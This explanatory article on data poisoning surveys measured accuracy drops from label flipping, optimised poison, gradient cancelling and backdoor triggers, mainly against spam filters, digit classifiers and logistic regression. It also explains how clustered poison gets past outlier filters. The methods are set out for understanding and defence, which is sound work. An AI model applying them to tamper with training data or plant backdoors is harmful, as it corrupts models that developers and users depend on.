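# Data poisoning: how tampered training data lowers model accuracy and introduces bias, and how large the measured effects are

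## What data poisoning is and how its effect is measured

Data poisoning is deliberate tampering with a machine-learning model's training data. An attacker adds, alters or relabels some of the examples, and a model trained on the tampered data makes errors it would not otherwise have made. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) traces the practice to 2006, when researchers corrupted a system that generates signatures for detecting computer worms. Poisoning attacks on spam filters followed in 2008.

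Published measurements of data poisoning's effects differ widely. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes an attack that made SpamBayes, a filter with over 700,000 downloads, misclassify 36% of legitimate messages by controlling 1% of its training messages. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022), adding poison equal to 3% of the training data lowered the accuracy of a neural network that reads handwritten digits from 99.13% to 98.02%. These results aren't directly comparable, because the first counts only misclassified legitimate messages while the second counts all errors. The 1% is also a share of all training messages, including the poisoned ones, whereas the 3% is relative to the data before poison was added.

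### Training data, loss and the test set

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories. A spam filter, for example, sorts emails into "spam" and "legitimate". It learns to do this from examples rather than from hand-written rules. The developer collects emails, each labeled with its correct category, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the internal numbers that determine its output) until the outputs match the labels as closely as possible.

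The loss puts a number on that match. Suppose the filter outputs a probability p that a message is spam. For a message labelled "spam", a common choice of loss is −ln p. An output of 0.99 then costs 0.01, and an output of 0.01 costs 4.6. Training searches for the parameters that give the lowest average loss over all the training examples. Nothing in this arithmetic checks whether a label is right. If somebody relabels the same message as legitimate, its loss becomes −ln(1 − p), the output of 0.99 now costs 4.6, and training pushes the parameters away from the correct answer. (SpamBayes works differently, computing a spam score for each word from counts of labelled messages, but it depends on those messages just as heavily.)

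A model can reach a low loss on its training examples by memorising them, so developers measure its accuracy on a separate test set that is not used in training. Accuracy is the percentage of test examples that the model classifies correctly. According to Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, developers usually put a model to use if its test accuracy is satisfactory, assuming that it will do as well on other data. Clean accuracy, the baseline for the effects described below, is the accuracy on untampered test data of a model trained on untampered data.

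### What an attacker can change

The simplest way to poison training data is to add examples. An attacker can send messages to an email filter that trains on incoming mail, or put material on the web for a developer to scrape. Lu and colleagues (2022) treat this as the realistic case, since altering data that a developer already holds normally means breaking into the developer's database. An attacker with that access can change the content of existing examples or change only their labels, which is called label flipping. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) treats both kinds of change as special cases of a broader attack, in which the attacker replaces up to a fixed number of examples with arbitrary new ones.

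Poisoned examples can have correct labels. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker controls an example's content but someone else labels it. NIST's example is malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence service but anti-virus tools label it. The emails that Nelson and colleagues used against SpamBayes were also correctly labelled as spam, and the harm came from the words in them. Optimised poison consists of examples whose content the attacker has computed to do the most damage after training. Lu and colleagues used it in their attack on the digit network.

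### Three aims

An indiscriminate attack tries to raise the model's error on ordinary inputs. NIST calls this availability poisoning, because a model that errs often enough is effectively unavailable. In a 2008 example, Nelson and colleagues attacked the spam filter SpamBayes with spam emails containing either an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words or the 90,000 most common words from Usenet discussion groups. Once the filter had trained on these emails as spam, it counted ordinary words as evidence of spam and began to misclassify legitimate mail. The Usenet list did more damage than the dictionary because it included slang and common misspellings. A spammer benefits from such an attack when the victim switches off the filter and sees the advertisements.

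A targeted attack aims to cause errors only on chosen inputs. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who wants to stop a customer from seeing a rival's bid. The contractor sends the customer spam containing the rival's company name, products and employees, so that the filter learns to classify the real bid as spam. The researchers simulated this attack on a mailbox of 5,000 messages, with an attacker who correctly guessed each word of the target message with a probability of one half. With 100 attack emails, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

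A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a pattern the attacker chose in advance. In *Application of BadNets in Spam Filters*, Roychoudhury and Veldanda (2023) used a fixed quotation at the foot of an email as the trigger. They appended it to a tenth of the spam in the training set and relabelled those messages as legitimate. They tried two quotations, and spam carrying them got past the poisoned filters 100% and 99.4% of the time, compared with 12% and 25% for filters trained on clean data. A backdoor requires more from the attacker than the other two aims, because someone must also place the trigger in the input when the model is in use.

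Of the three, only the indiscriminate attack should show up in overall accuracy. NIST considers such attacks usually detectable from standard performance metrics. A targeted attack may change the answer on one message among thousands, and *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) states that these attacks are harder to detect because they cause no significant performance loss. Backdoors leave accuracy largely intact because ordinary test data does not contain the trigger. According to *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), a backdoored model also has low error on the corrupted training set, so neither training error nor test accuracy reveals the attack. Roychoudhury and Veldanda's filters scored 97.9% on clean email with the backdoor and between 97.2% and 97.4% without it.

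Khan and Abusager (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, tested two of the aims with the same protocol. They trained logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on 8,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Flipping 5% of the labels at random lowered accuracy from 90.05% to 87.65%. For the backdoor, they stamped a small white square on some of the images, again at a rate of 5%, and relabelled those images as zeros. Accuracy was 90.10%, but the model classified 98.6% of stamped test images as zeros. The study is small and used one random seed, so very small differences aren't meaningful (with 2,000 test images, the apparent gain of 0.05 points is a single image), but the contrast between the two attacks is far too large for that to matter. A backdoor can also lower accuracy, however. When they raised the rate to 20%,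 the backdoor lowered another linear classifier's accuracy by 3.3 points on a dataset of clothing images.

### What the attacker knows

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the training data, the model and the training procedure. In NIST's classification, a white-box attacker knows all of this, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing, and a grey-box attacker is somewhere in between. *Exact Certification* assumes an extreme white-box attacker, who knows the model's parameter values at every step of training. Hardly any real attacker could know this much, but researchers make the assumption because it shows how bad the worst case can get.

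For indiscriminate attacks, Lu and colleagues classify attackers more finely by what they know. The strongest attacker knows even the test data. The next knows the training data, the model and the training procedure, and their own method assumes this level of knowledge. The weakest knows only the training data, which is enough for flipping labels. An attacker who doesn't know the real model may still be able to attack it by building a substitute. In the procedure Cinà and colleagues describe, the attacker gathers data resembling the victim's, trains a surrogate model on it, crafts poison against the surrogate, and uses the same poison on the real target.

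The grades are not always easy to apply. NIST classifies the 2008 spam attack as white-box, but the basic dictionary version required no knowledge of the victim's mail except its language. Nelson and colleagues measured how much extra knowledge helped the targeted attack. An attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target message changed how the filter classified 60% of targets.

### Measuring the damage

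Most papers report an accuracy drop, which is the accuracy of a model trained on clean data minus the accuracy of the poisoned model, in percentage points, with both measured on the same untampered test data. For a fair comparison, Lu and colleagues (2022) train the model on clean data and record its test accuracy, generate the poison, then retrain from scratch on the clean and poisoned data together, using the same settings.

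A drop in percentage points is easy to confuse with a relative drop. If accuracy falls from 95% to 90%, it drops by 5 percentage points. The model gives about 5.3% fewer correct answers (5 divided by 95) and makes twice as many errors, since its error rate rises from 5% to 10%. A writer can make the same result sound alarming or reassuring by choosing which of these figures to report.

In a very similar result from the 2022 experiments, a 3% dose of poison lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, from 94.95% to 89.41% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, later quoted this as a "5.54% accuracy drop", meaning 5.54 percentage points. The relative drop is 5.8%, and errors slightly more than doubled. A smaller network in the same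 experiments fell from 69.44% to 65.15%. This drop of 4.29 points is not much smaller, but the network's errors rose by only 14% because it made so many to begin with. Khan and Abusager report drops as fractions, so 0.0240 in their tables means 2.4 points.

The 36% from the spam study is a different measure, since it covers only legitimate mail. Half of the messages in the main experiment were spam, and the attack had little effect on those. Overall accuracy therefore fell by at most about 18 points, which is still a very large drop for a filter.

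When a language model writes free text, there is seldom one right answer, so researchers often report perplexity, the exponential of the model's average loss per token (a word or piece of a word) on held-out text. Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gave equal probability to 20 possible next tokens, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 20.

### Measuring the dose

Papers state the amount of poison in two ways. The poison ratio is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones, and the poison share is the number of poisoned examples divided by all training examples. One follows from the other:

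share = ratio / (1 + ratio)

| Poison ratio | Poisoned examples added to 10,000 clean ones | Calculation | Poison share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 300 | 0.03 / 1.03 | 2.9% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.10 / 1.10 | 9.1% |
| 100% | 10,000 | 1.00 / 2.00 | 50% |

The choice between a ratio and a share hardly matters at small doses but matters a lot at large ones. A reader who sees "100% poison" may well conclude that no clean data was left, but as a ratio it means that half of the training set was still clean. Lu and colleagues state ratios in both of their papers. Khan and Abusager's 5% is a share, because they altered 400 of their 8,000 images and added none. Nelson and colleagues' 1% is also a share, although they added 101 messages to an original 10,000.

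The poison share depends on the unit counted as well as the denominator. An email containing a whole dictionary is very long. Nelson and colleagues report that when attack emails made up 2% of the messages, the Usenet version contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as the entire original mailbox, so poison made up roughly 86% of all tokens. The claim that 1% of the data can ruin a filter is therefore true of messages but not of the volume of text. Their figures for the experiment on guessing words are also inconsistent, because they give the 300 attack emails as 16% of the original training set, but 300 is 6% of a 5,000-message mailbox.

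### Two meanings of bias

"Bias" can mean systematic error, where mistakes tend to go in one direction. The dictionary attack produces this kind of bias because it makes a filter more likely to mark legitimate mail as spam but barely changes how the filter handles actual spam. "Bias" can also mean unequal treatment of groups of people, as when a loan-screening model rejects creditworthy applicants from one group more often than those from another.

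Systematic error and unequal treatment of groups can each occur without the other. A poisoned filter that blocks every user's legitimate mail at the same rate has a systematic error but treats its users alike. Cinà and colleagues also point to research on attacks that damage a model's fairness while preserving its accuracy. If a group makes up 10% of the test set and the model's accuracy for that group falls by 20 points, overall accuracy falls by only 2 points, provided accuracy for everyone else is unchanged. Detecting this kind of harm requires comparing groups, for instance by how often each one receives a favourable decision.

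## How a few altered examples change what a model learns

Training minimises the average loss over all the examples in the training set, so each one affects the result. At any setting of the parameters, each example pulls them in the direction that would lower its own loss fastest, and the pull is stronger the more steeply that loss falls (mathematically, the pull is the negative gradient of the example's loss). Different examples pull in different directions, and training settles where the pulls cancel. Poisoned examples add their own pulls, so training settles on different parameter values.

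### A worked example

Take a line through the origin, y = wx, whose slope w is the only parameter. Least-squares regression chooses the slope that minimises the sum of squared errors. If the loss of each point is half its squared error, its pull on the slope is

pull = x(y − wx)

which is the error multiplied by x. Let the clean data be 100 points at x = 1, y = 1. Each pulls with 1 − w, so the pulls vanish at a slope of 1.

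An attacker now adds three points at x = 1, y = −1. Each of these pulls with −1 − w, and the new balance is

100(1 − w) + 3(−1 − w) = 0

The solution is w = 97/103, or 0.94, so a poison ratio of 3% has lowered the slope by about 6%. Suppose the attacker puts the three points at x = 10, y = −10 instead. The balance becomes

100(1 − w) + 3 × 10(−10 − 10w) = 0

and the slope is −200/400, or −0.5. The line now runs downhill, although 100 of the 103 points lie on a line that runs uphill.

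Both sets of poison contain three points on the line y = −x, but the second set does far more damage because its points are further from the origin. A more distant point has a larger error, and the same error also pulls harder on the fitted line, so moving a poisoned point from x = 1 to x = 10 multiplies its pull by 100. Statisticians call this effect of a point's position its leverage. The damage depends on the leverage of the poisoned points as well as their number, and a single point at x = 10, y = −10 would be enough to flatten the fitted line completely.

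If the attacker can choose any values, one added point can give a least-squares fit any slope. For example, adding a point at x = 1, y = −605 gives a slope of −5. Lu and colleagues (2023) prove more generally that an attacker with unrestricted values can drive least-squares regression to any chosen model with any non-zero amount of poisoned data.

### Why classifiers resist better

Classifiers usually train on a different loss. In logistic regression with a single weight w, the model gives an input x a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−wx)) of being positive. With the logarithmic loss from the spam example, the size of an example's pull is the size of x multiplied by the probability the model gives to the opposite of the example's label. That probability can't exceed 1, so a huge error produces a huge pull only if x is also huge. The pull falls close to zero once the model confidently predicts the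 example's label.

Suppose a logistic regression whose only parameter is a weight w is trained on 100 clean examples at x = 1 with positive labels, and an attacker adds three at x = 10 with negative labels. Training settles at w = 0.85, where the clean and poisoned examples pull w equally in opposite directions. The model still classifies all the clean examples correctly, giving each a 70% probability of being positive. In least squares, poison in the same position reversed the slope of the line.

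To hold the weight at −0.5, the attacker would need at least 112 poisoned examples to balance the 100 clean ones. A model with that weight gives the attacker's labels a probability of over 99%, so each poisoned example pulls with a force of only 0.07. In the least-squares example, each poisoned point was still pulling with a force of 50 at a slope of −0.5. Each clean example is now misclassified and pulls back with a force of 0.62. Moving the poisoned examples further out weakens their pull, because the probability the model gives to the other label shrinks faster than x grows. Their pull is strongest at about x = 2.6, where it reaches 0.56.

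Lu and colleagues (2023) show that this ceiling holds for logistic regression in general. When a bad model classifies an example as labelled, the example's pull multiplied by the model's weights can't exceed about 0.28, wherever the attacker places it. In the case above, this product is 0.56 × 0.5. Support vector machines, another kind of linear classifier, use the hinge loss, which has a similar ceiling. The usual loss for more than two classes also has a ceiling, which rises to about 1.1 with ten classes. Because of these ceilings, an attacker generally needs a minimum amount of poison to produce a chosen bad classifier.

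The ceiling does not make classifiers safe, because accuracy depends only on which side of the boundary an example falls on. Any weight below zero misclassifies all 100 clean examples, and three poisoned examples at about x = 77 would hold the weight at −0.017. However, real inputs usually have a limited range. A pixel can't be 77 times brighter than white, and a developer can discard or clip values outside the range.

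### The attacker's problem

An attacker who wants to do the most damage has to solve two optimisation problems, one inside the other. With L for the loss and P for the set of poisoned examples, they are

choose P to maximise L(clean data; ŵ)

where ŵ is the w that minimises L(clean data and P together; w)

The inner problem is the developer's ordinary training run. In the outer problem, the attacker looks for the poison that gives the trained model the highest loss on clean data. Lu and colleagues (2022) describe this as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader (here, the attacker) moves first and a follower (the developer) makes the best reply.

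Poisoned examples are hard to design because they affect the loss the attacker wants to raise only through the trained parameters. The attacker must therefore work out how training would respond to each change. In the 2022 experiments on handwritten digits, a 3% poisoning rate meant 1,260 poisoned images of 784 pixels each, or about a million adjustable numbers. Testing each number separately would take about a million training runs, and the attacker would have to start again after the first adjustment.

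Poisoning does little damage if the attacker ignores how the model will change when it trains on the poisoned data. When Lu and colleagues (2022) computed poison against a fixed model, a small neural network lost 0.02 points of accuracy after retraining, compared with 1.50 when the model kept training during the attack. They also tried a simpler attack that maximises the loss on the whole training set, both clean and poisoned. Poisoned examples can raise that loss just by being hard to fit, and this attack did no harm to neural networks, one of which gained 0.42 points of accuracy.

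For simple models, an attacker can avoid retraining the model to test each candidate attack. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has exactly one optimal set of weights, where the gradients from the training examples and the penalty add up to zero, so the attacker can use this condition in place of training. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, did this on eight datasets, with about 60 to 1,400 training examples each. On seven of them, computing an attack took less than a second on average.

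These were good attacks, but nobody knows whether they were the best possible. Costa and colleagues also ran a solver designed to find the strongest attack and prove that it is the strongest, but none of its 128 one-hour runs produced a proof. In the better of their two formulations, the proven upper limit on the clean-data loss was between 4% and 78% above the loss from the strongest attack found. Measured damage is therefore a lower bound on the damage the same amount of poison could do, even for one of the simplest classifiers in use.

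The effect of the same dose also varied widely between datasets, with 5% poison lowering accuracy by anywhere from about 1 to 26 points. Costa and colleagues suggest that a model that classifies clean examples by a wide margin has to shift further before its answers change, and that the same pull moves the fitted weights of some models more than others. Both explanations fit the balance account well, but the researchers present them as hypotheses and did not measure either.

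### Three families of attack

Random label flipping is the weakest attack. It requires no knowledge of the model and almost no computation. The content of the flipped examples is ordinary, so their leverage is too. When there are many classes, the flipped examples also pull the model towards many different wrong answers, and these effects partly cancel.

In chosen label flipping, the attacker still changes only labels but selects the examples whose flips do the most harm. If 97 of the 100 clean points in the least-squares example are at x = 1, y = 1 and the other three are at x = 10, y = 10, the slope is still 1. Reversing the sign of y for three of the near points lowers the slope to 0.98, while reversing it for the three far points lowers the slope to −0.51. An attacker who picked three points at random would miss all the far ones 91% of the time.

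Finding the best set of examples to alter is easy in this case but hard in general, since there are 161,700 ways to choose even three examples from 100. Attackers therefore use approximations. Lu and colleagues (2022) list the chosen-flip attack among earlier work. It handles only two classes, and its inventors tested it on toy data.

For comparison, Lu and colleagues (2022) relabelled each digit y as 10 − y, so that a 1 became a 9. This rule gives each digit a consistent wrong label, unlike random flipping, but it isn't tailored to the model. As printed, it leaves fives unchanged and gives zeros no valid label, so the real poisoning rate may have been a little lower than stated. Label flips barely affected neural networks. On colour photographs, a 3% poisoning rate lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by only 0.16 points, a small fraction of the damage from optimised poison.

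Optimised poison is the strongest kind because the attacker also controls the content of the examples, and therefore how strongly they influence the model. Most methods use gradients. The attacker starts with copies of clean examples and calculates how a small change to each would affect the trained model's loss on clean data. The attacker then makes the changes that raise that loss, lets the model train a little further, and repeats.

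The calculation combines three quantities: how much a change to the poison alters its pull, how far an extra pull moves the balance point, and how much that movement raises the clean loss. In the least-squares example with three poisoned points at x = 1, lowering one poisoned point's y by 1 changes its pull by −1. The stiffness is the sum of all the squared x values, which is 103, so the slope falls by 1/103. For a network with millions of parameters, the stiffness is an enormous matrix, and the attacker has to approximate its effect.

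Older gradient methods generated poisoned examples one at a time. Lu and colleagues (2022) found that one of these methods took 2,153 hours, about 90 days, to attack a small network on the digit images. Their own method trains a second network to turn clean images into poisoned ones, thousands at a time. It took 75 hours and did more damage, but attacking ResNet-18 still took 162 hours with eight graphics processors.

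#### Gradient cancelling

In an attack that Lu and colleagues (2023) call gradient cancelling, the attacker first picks a bad model, then looks for data that would keep further training from changing that model. This reverses the approach of searching for poison first and seeing what model it produces.

To obtain the bad model, they take a network trained on clean data and overwrite its parameters directly, changing them by a limited amount in the direction that raises the loss. No poisoned data is involved yet. They then calculate the average pull of the clean data on the bad model's parameters. This pull is normally large, because the clean data would drag the model back towards good answers. Finally, they take a random sample of clean examples and adjust their content, leaving the labels alone, until the sample's pull cancels the clean data's. With ε for the poison ratio, the quantity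 to minimise is

½ ‖average clean pull + ε × average poison pull‖²

In the least-squares example, the attacker wants to hold the slope at −0.5, where the 100 clean points would pull on it with a force of 100 × 1.5 = 150. To cancel this, three poisoned points must pull with −50 each. The poisoned points at x = 10, y = −10 do this, and three points at x = 1, y = −50.5 would too.

The bad model stays fixed, so the attacker doesn't have to retrain any model while computing the poison. This greatly reduces the computation needed, and the resulting poison was also stronger. At the same 3% poisoning rate, ResNet-18 lost 13.73 points of accuracy instead of 5.54. Some of this strength comes from extreme inputs. Restricting the poison to the range of the clean images roughly halved the damage to logistic regression on the digit data, which is consistent with the leverage account.

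Cancelling the pulls does not guarantee that the attack will work. If the loss has many points where training can settle, a model trained from scratch may settle at one the attacker didn't intend. Lu and colleagues (2023) therefore reported accuracy after retraining, not the accuracy of the bad model they were aiming for. With enough poison, the two were close. On the digit data, a convolutional network, a type designed for images, lost 23.77 points of accuracy, against a target drop of 24.78 points.

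### Why deep networks are harder to damage

Before gradient cancelling, researchers struggled to lower a deep network's accuracy by more than a few points with a small amount of poisoned data. There are three common explanations for this, and the experiments test some more thoroughly than others.

A linear classifier works with fixed inputs, so the poison only has to cancel the clean data's pull on one set of weights. A deep network uses many layers to learn the features that its final layer classifies, so the poison must cancel the pull on all the layers at once. Lu and colleagues (2023) show mathematically that a dose large enough to hold the final layer in place may not be enough for the whole network.

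Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) partly tested this explanation in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*. They froze the feature layers of a ResNet-18 and trained only a linear final layer, so the attack did not have to cancel gradients in the layers below. With 3% poison, gradient cancelling then lowered accuracy by 29.54 points, about twice as much as when the whole network was trainable. This supports the explanation, but the poisoned images looked like noise and had values around 100 times larger than clean ones. When the researchers required the images to stay in the normal range and resemble clean photographs, accuracy fell by only 2.50 points.

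Another of their experiments helps to explain the collapse. When they skipped the images and inserted poisoned features directly, a 3% dose lowered accuracy by 36.61 points, almost exactly the drop expected from the chosen bad model. The final layer was therefore easy to poison, but it was hard to find a normal-looking image that the frozen layers would turn into the required features. A method designed for that search restored some of the attack's effect, lowering accuracy by 6.30 to 14.37 points depending on how closely the images had to resemble clean ones.

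The comparison with a fully trainable network is also imperfect. The frozen network had learned its features without labels, its clean accuracy was 89.71% rather than 94.95%, and its attackers were aiming for a worse model. Lu and colleagues (2024) do show that frozen features can be a substantial obstacle to realistic-looking poison. It is still unclear how much protection features provide when they continue to adapt during training.

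The second explanation is that network training is non-convex, meaning that the loss has many valleys instead of one. Where training ends depends on the route it takes, and an attacker who must fix the poison in advance can't easily predict or steer that route. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) describes an attacker who can steer it by seeing the network's current parameters at every training step and adding new poison to each batch of data. The attacker first computes a harmful parameter update, such as one that reverses the update from the clean data, and then searches for images and labels that produce something close to it.

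With this access, as little as 1% poison reduced image classifiers to random guessing. A non-convex loss evidently does not protect against an attacker who can adapt, but it may still protect against ordinary poisoning, where the attacker supplies the data once and has no further influence. Bouaziz and colleagues describe their setting as a worst case. Because the experiment changed the attacker's access rather than the shape of the loss, it doesn't show how much of a network's usual resistance is due to non-convexity.

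The last explanation is that large networks can memorise odd examples with little effect on their other answers. A linear model has to fit mislabelled and clean examples with the same few weights, so many of the mislabelled ones stay misclassified and keep influencing those weights. A large network may have enough spare capacity to fit each mislabelled example separately. The example's loss then falls almost to zero, and it has almost no further influence on training.

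Networks can tolerate large numbers of wrong labels, which is the usual evidence that they memorise them. When Lu and colleagues (2022) flipped labels at a poison ratio of 100% (half of the training set), two networks lost only 0.1 and 0.07 points of accuracy on the digit data. But memorisation may play no part in this result. If the wrong labels were spread randomly over the nine other digits, each digit's correct label would still be about nine times as common as any one wrong label. A network that learned only the most common label for each digit would do well without memorising anything.

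If the flips instead followed the 10 − y rule from the 3% experiment, half of the images of a 1 would have been labelled 9, and it would be very hard to explain how any network lost so little accuracy, with or without memorisation. The 2022 experiment measured only the final accuracy, so memorisation is a plausible explanation that it didn't test directly. A direct test would check whether the networks had fitted the mislabelled images, and whether smaller networks that couldn't fit them lost more accuracy.

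## Measured accuracy loss in linear classifiers

A linear classifier multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and chooses a class by whether the score is above or below zero. Logistic regression and linear support vector machines (SVMs) both work this way and differ mainly in the loss they minimise. Researchers have attacked both with small amounts of optimised poisoned data, and accuracy fell by anywhere from almost nothing to more than 30 percentage points. Most of this variation comes from the dataset, and nobody can yet fully explain it.

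### Early attacks on support vector machines

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, used gradients to move an added training point to wherever it did the most harm. According to a later survey, *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a single point raised the error on handwritten digits to between 15% and 20%. The survey does not give the error without poisoning alongside that figure, so the loss of accuracy cannot be calculated from it. The training set must also have been very small, because when later researchers attacked a set of 13,007 images of ones and sevens, about 130 added images raised the error to only 4%. The 2012 method did not try to evade outlier filters, which discard unusual-looking examples before training.

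Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, asked how much damage any attack could do once such a filter is in place. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, later used similar reasoning to derive a simple upper limit. An SVM's hinge loss is at least 1 for every misclassified example and never negative, so the average loss can't be lower than the error rate. Training also picks the weights with the lowest total loss, which means that the poisoned model can't do worse on the combined data than the clean model would have done. Leaving aside the penalty on large weights, it follows that

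poisoned model's error ≤ clean model's loss on clean data + ε × worst loss

where ε is the poison ratio and "worst loss" is the highest loss the clean model could have on any example the attacker is allowed to add. With a clean loss of 0.05, a 3% ratio and a worst loss of 5, the error can't exceed 20%. Filtering helps because it keeps the attacker away from the most extreme positions, which lowers the worst loss.

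*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) reports that in the 2017 study, with two filters in place, no attack at a poisoning ratio of 3% or less could significantly raise the error on ones and sevens. At 30%, an attack raised the error by 39 percentage points despite the filters, from a clean error of under 1%. The attacker had added enough poison to shift the class averages that one of the filters used to identify outliers. Costa and colleagues add that the guarantee assumes that training and test data are alike and that the filter keeps all the clean examples.

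In their own 2018 experiments, Koh and colleagues attacked a linear SVM on the same four datasets with a poison ratio of 3%. They tested each attack against five outlier filters, one at a time, and counted only the smallest of the five increases in error. The table lists the highest errors they report.

| Dataset | Task | Clean training examples | Clean error | Error with 3% poison, after filtering |
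|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | Ones or sevens | 13,007 | 0.7% | Little change |
| Dogfish | Dogs or fish, from image features | 1,800 | 1.3% | 8% |
| Enron | Spam or legitimate email | 4,137 | 2.9% | 24% |
| IMDB | Positive or negative film reviews | 25,000 | 11.9% | 29% |

On the Enron dataset, a poisoning ratio of 1%, or about 41 emails, raised the error to 13%. The figures are not exact to the percentage point, since Koh and colleagues report the result of one 3% attack on Enron as 21% in the text and 23% in a caption. The attacker in these experiments also knew the test set, which most real attackers could not know.

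### How poison gets past outlier filters

Each filter discarded the most unusual 5% of each class, which was more examples than the attacker had added. It would have removed most of the poison if the poisoned examples had looked the most unusual. Older attacks produced conspicuous poison because they optimised each example separately, which left the examples scattered, often far from one another and from the clean data. None of the existing attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past the filters. Even after they adapted the standard gradient method to respect the filters' limits, it never raised the error on Enron above 10%.

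The new attacks exploit two weaknesses. One is that some filters compare each example with the rest of the training set, which includes the poison. A nearest-neighbour filter, for instance, measures the distance from each example to its fifth-nearest neighbour and discards the most isolated ones. If the attacker puts many poisoned examples in almost the same place, each one's fifth-nearest neighbour is also poisoned and the distance is close to zero. Clustering also helps against a filter that trains a preliminary model and discards the examples it fits worst. Fitting one odd example reduces the model's total training loss only a little, but fitting fifty identical ones reduces it a lot, so the model learns to fit the cluster.

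Koh and colleagues prove that clustering the poisoned points need not weaken an attack. For a two-class SVM or logistic regression, if the filter's limits are fixed and form a convex region, the attacker can reproduce the effect of any set of poisoned points with two distinct points, one in each class, repeated as often as necessary (the proof allows fractional copies). A developer could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can avoid this by adding a little random noise to each copy.

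The other weakness is that some filters are predictable. The simplest removes examples that lie beyond a cut-off distance from the average of their class. If poison makes up 3% of a class, that average moves by only 3% of the distance between the average of the clean examples and the average of the poisoned ones. This stability protects the filter from manipulation, but it also lets an attacker who knows the clean data predict the cut-off. The attacker then searches for the most harmful poison that stays within it.

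For their fastest attack, Koh and colleagues first chose a bad model they wanted the developer to end up with, an approach gradient cancelling later used on neural networks. They could then require every poisoned example to have a low loss under that model. A filter that discards high-loss examples is unlikely to remove the poison, because the poisoned model fits it well. This attack took 27 seconds to raise the error on Enron to 17%, compared with 286 minutes for their improved gradient attack.

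Text was harder to poison because word counts must be whole numbers. An optimiser may produce a count of 0.01 for a word, which random rounding occasionally turns into 1. If the word has a large weight, this can push the email outside the filter's limits. Koh and colleagues allowed for rounding when they set the limits, which raised the final error by a few points. The resulting word counts might not correspond to any grammatical email, so a person reading them could notice something wrong. Koh and colleagues studied only automated filters because they considered real training sets too large to inspect by hand.

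Two of the filters helped. Without the limit on distance from the class average, an attacker could change the model almost arbitrarily. A filter that measures distance only along the line between the two class averages lowered the error an attacker could cause by another few points. The nearest-neighbour filter, and one that flags departures from the data's main directions of variation, contributed almost nothing.

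Suya and colleagues measured how much filtering helps by attacking an SVM on Enron with and without a combination of two distance filters. Poisoning raised the error from 2.9% to 34.8% without the filters and from 3.2% to 28.8% with them. The filters therefore prevented about 6 of the 32 points of damage and reduced clean accuracy by 0.3 points. Filtering can stop crude poison and limit how extreme carefully designed poison can be, but on a vulnerable dataset most of the damage remains.

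### Logistic regression on eight datasets

In 2026, Costa and colleagues tested a wider range of tabular data. They trained logistic regression on 30% of the examples in each of eight datasets and tested it on the rest, repeating this for five random splits of each dataset. They scaled every feature to between 0 and 1 and let the attacker choose any values in that range. Poison ratios ran from 5% to 20%, and the developer used no filter. The table gives the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, and in the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), a measure of how closely predictions follow the true classes.

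| Dataset | What the model predicts | Accuracy drop, 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | MCC drop, 5% | MCC drop, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | Breast cancer | 1.4 | 3.5 | 7.4 | 9.9 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Smarket | Direction of the S&P 500 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| fgl | Window glass or other glass | 1.5 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 17.1 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| College | Type of university | 14.4 | 18.0 | 18.5 | 18.5 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
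| OJ | Brand of orange juice | 3.5 | 6.4 | 7.9 | 9.3 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Banknote | Counterfeit notes | 13.2 | 17.6 | 21.8 | 28.7 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Ionosphere | Type of radar return | 2.7 | 6.8 | 9.4 | 9.9 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Spambase | Spam | 26.0 | 26.7 | 26.5 | 26.7 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Poisoning reduced accuracy least on Smarket, but the clean model had no predictive skill to lose. It was right 51.2% of the time, slightly less often than if it had always predicted a rise, since the market rose in 52% of the examples. A small accuracy drop is evidence of robustness only if the clean model does better than this kind of baseline.

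#### Damage that accuracy hides

When one class is much larger than the other, a useless model can still have respectable accuracy. In College, 73% of the universities belong to one class, so a model that puts every university in that class is right 73% of the time. The MCC corrects for this. It counts correct and incorrect answers in each class, with "positive" as the name for one of the two:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

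TP and TN are the numbers of positives and negatives the model gets right, FP is the number of negatives it calls positive, and FN is the number of positives it calls negative. A perfect model scores 1, and a model whose answers are unrelated to the truth scores about 0.

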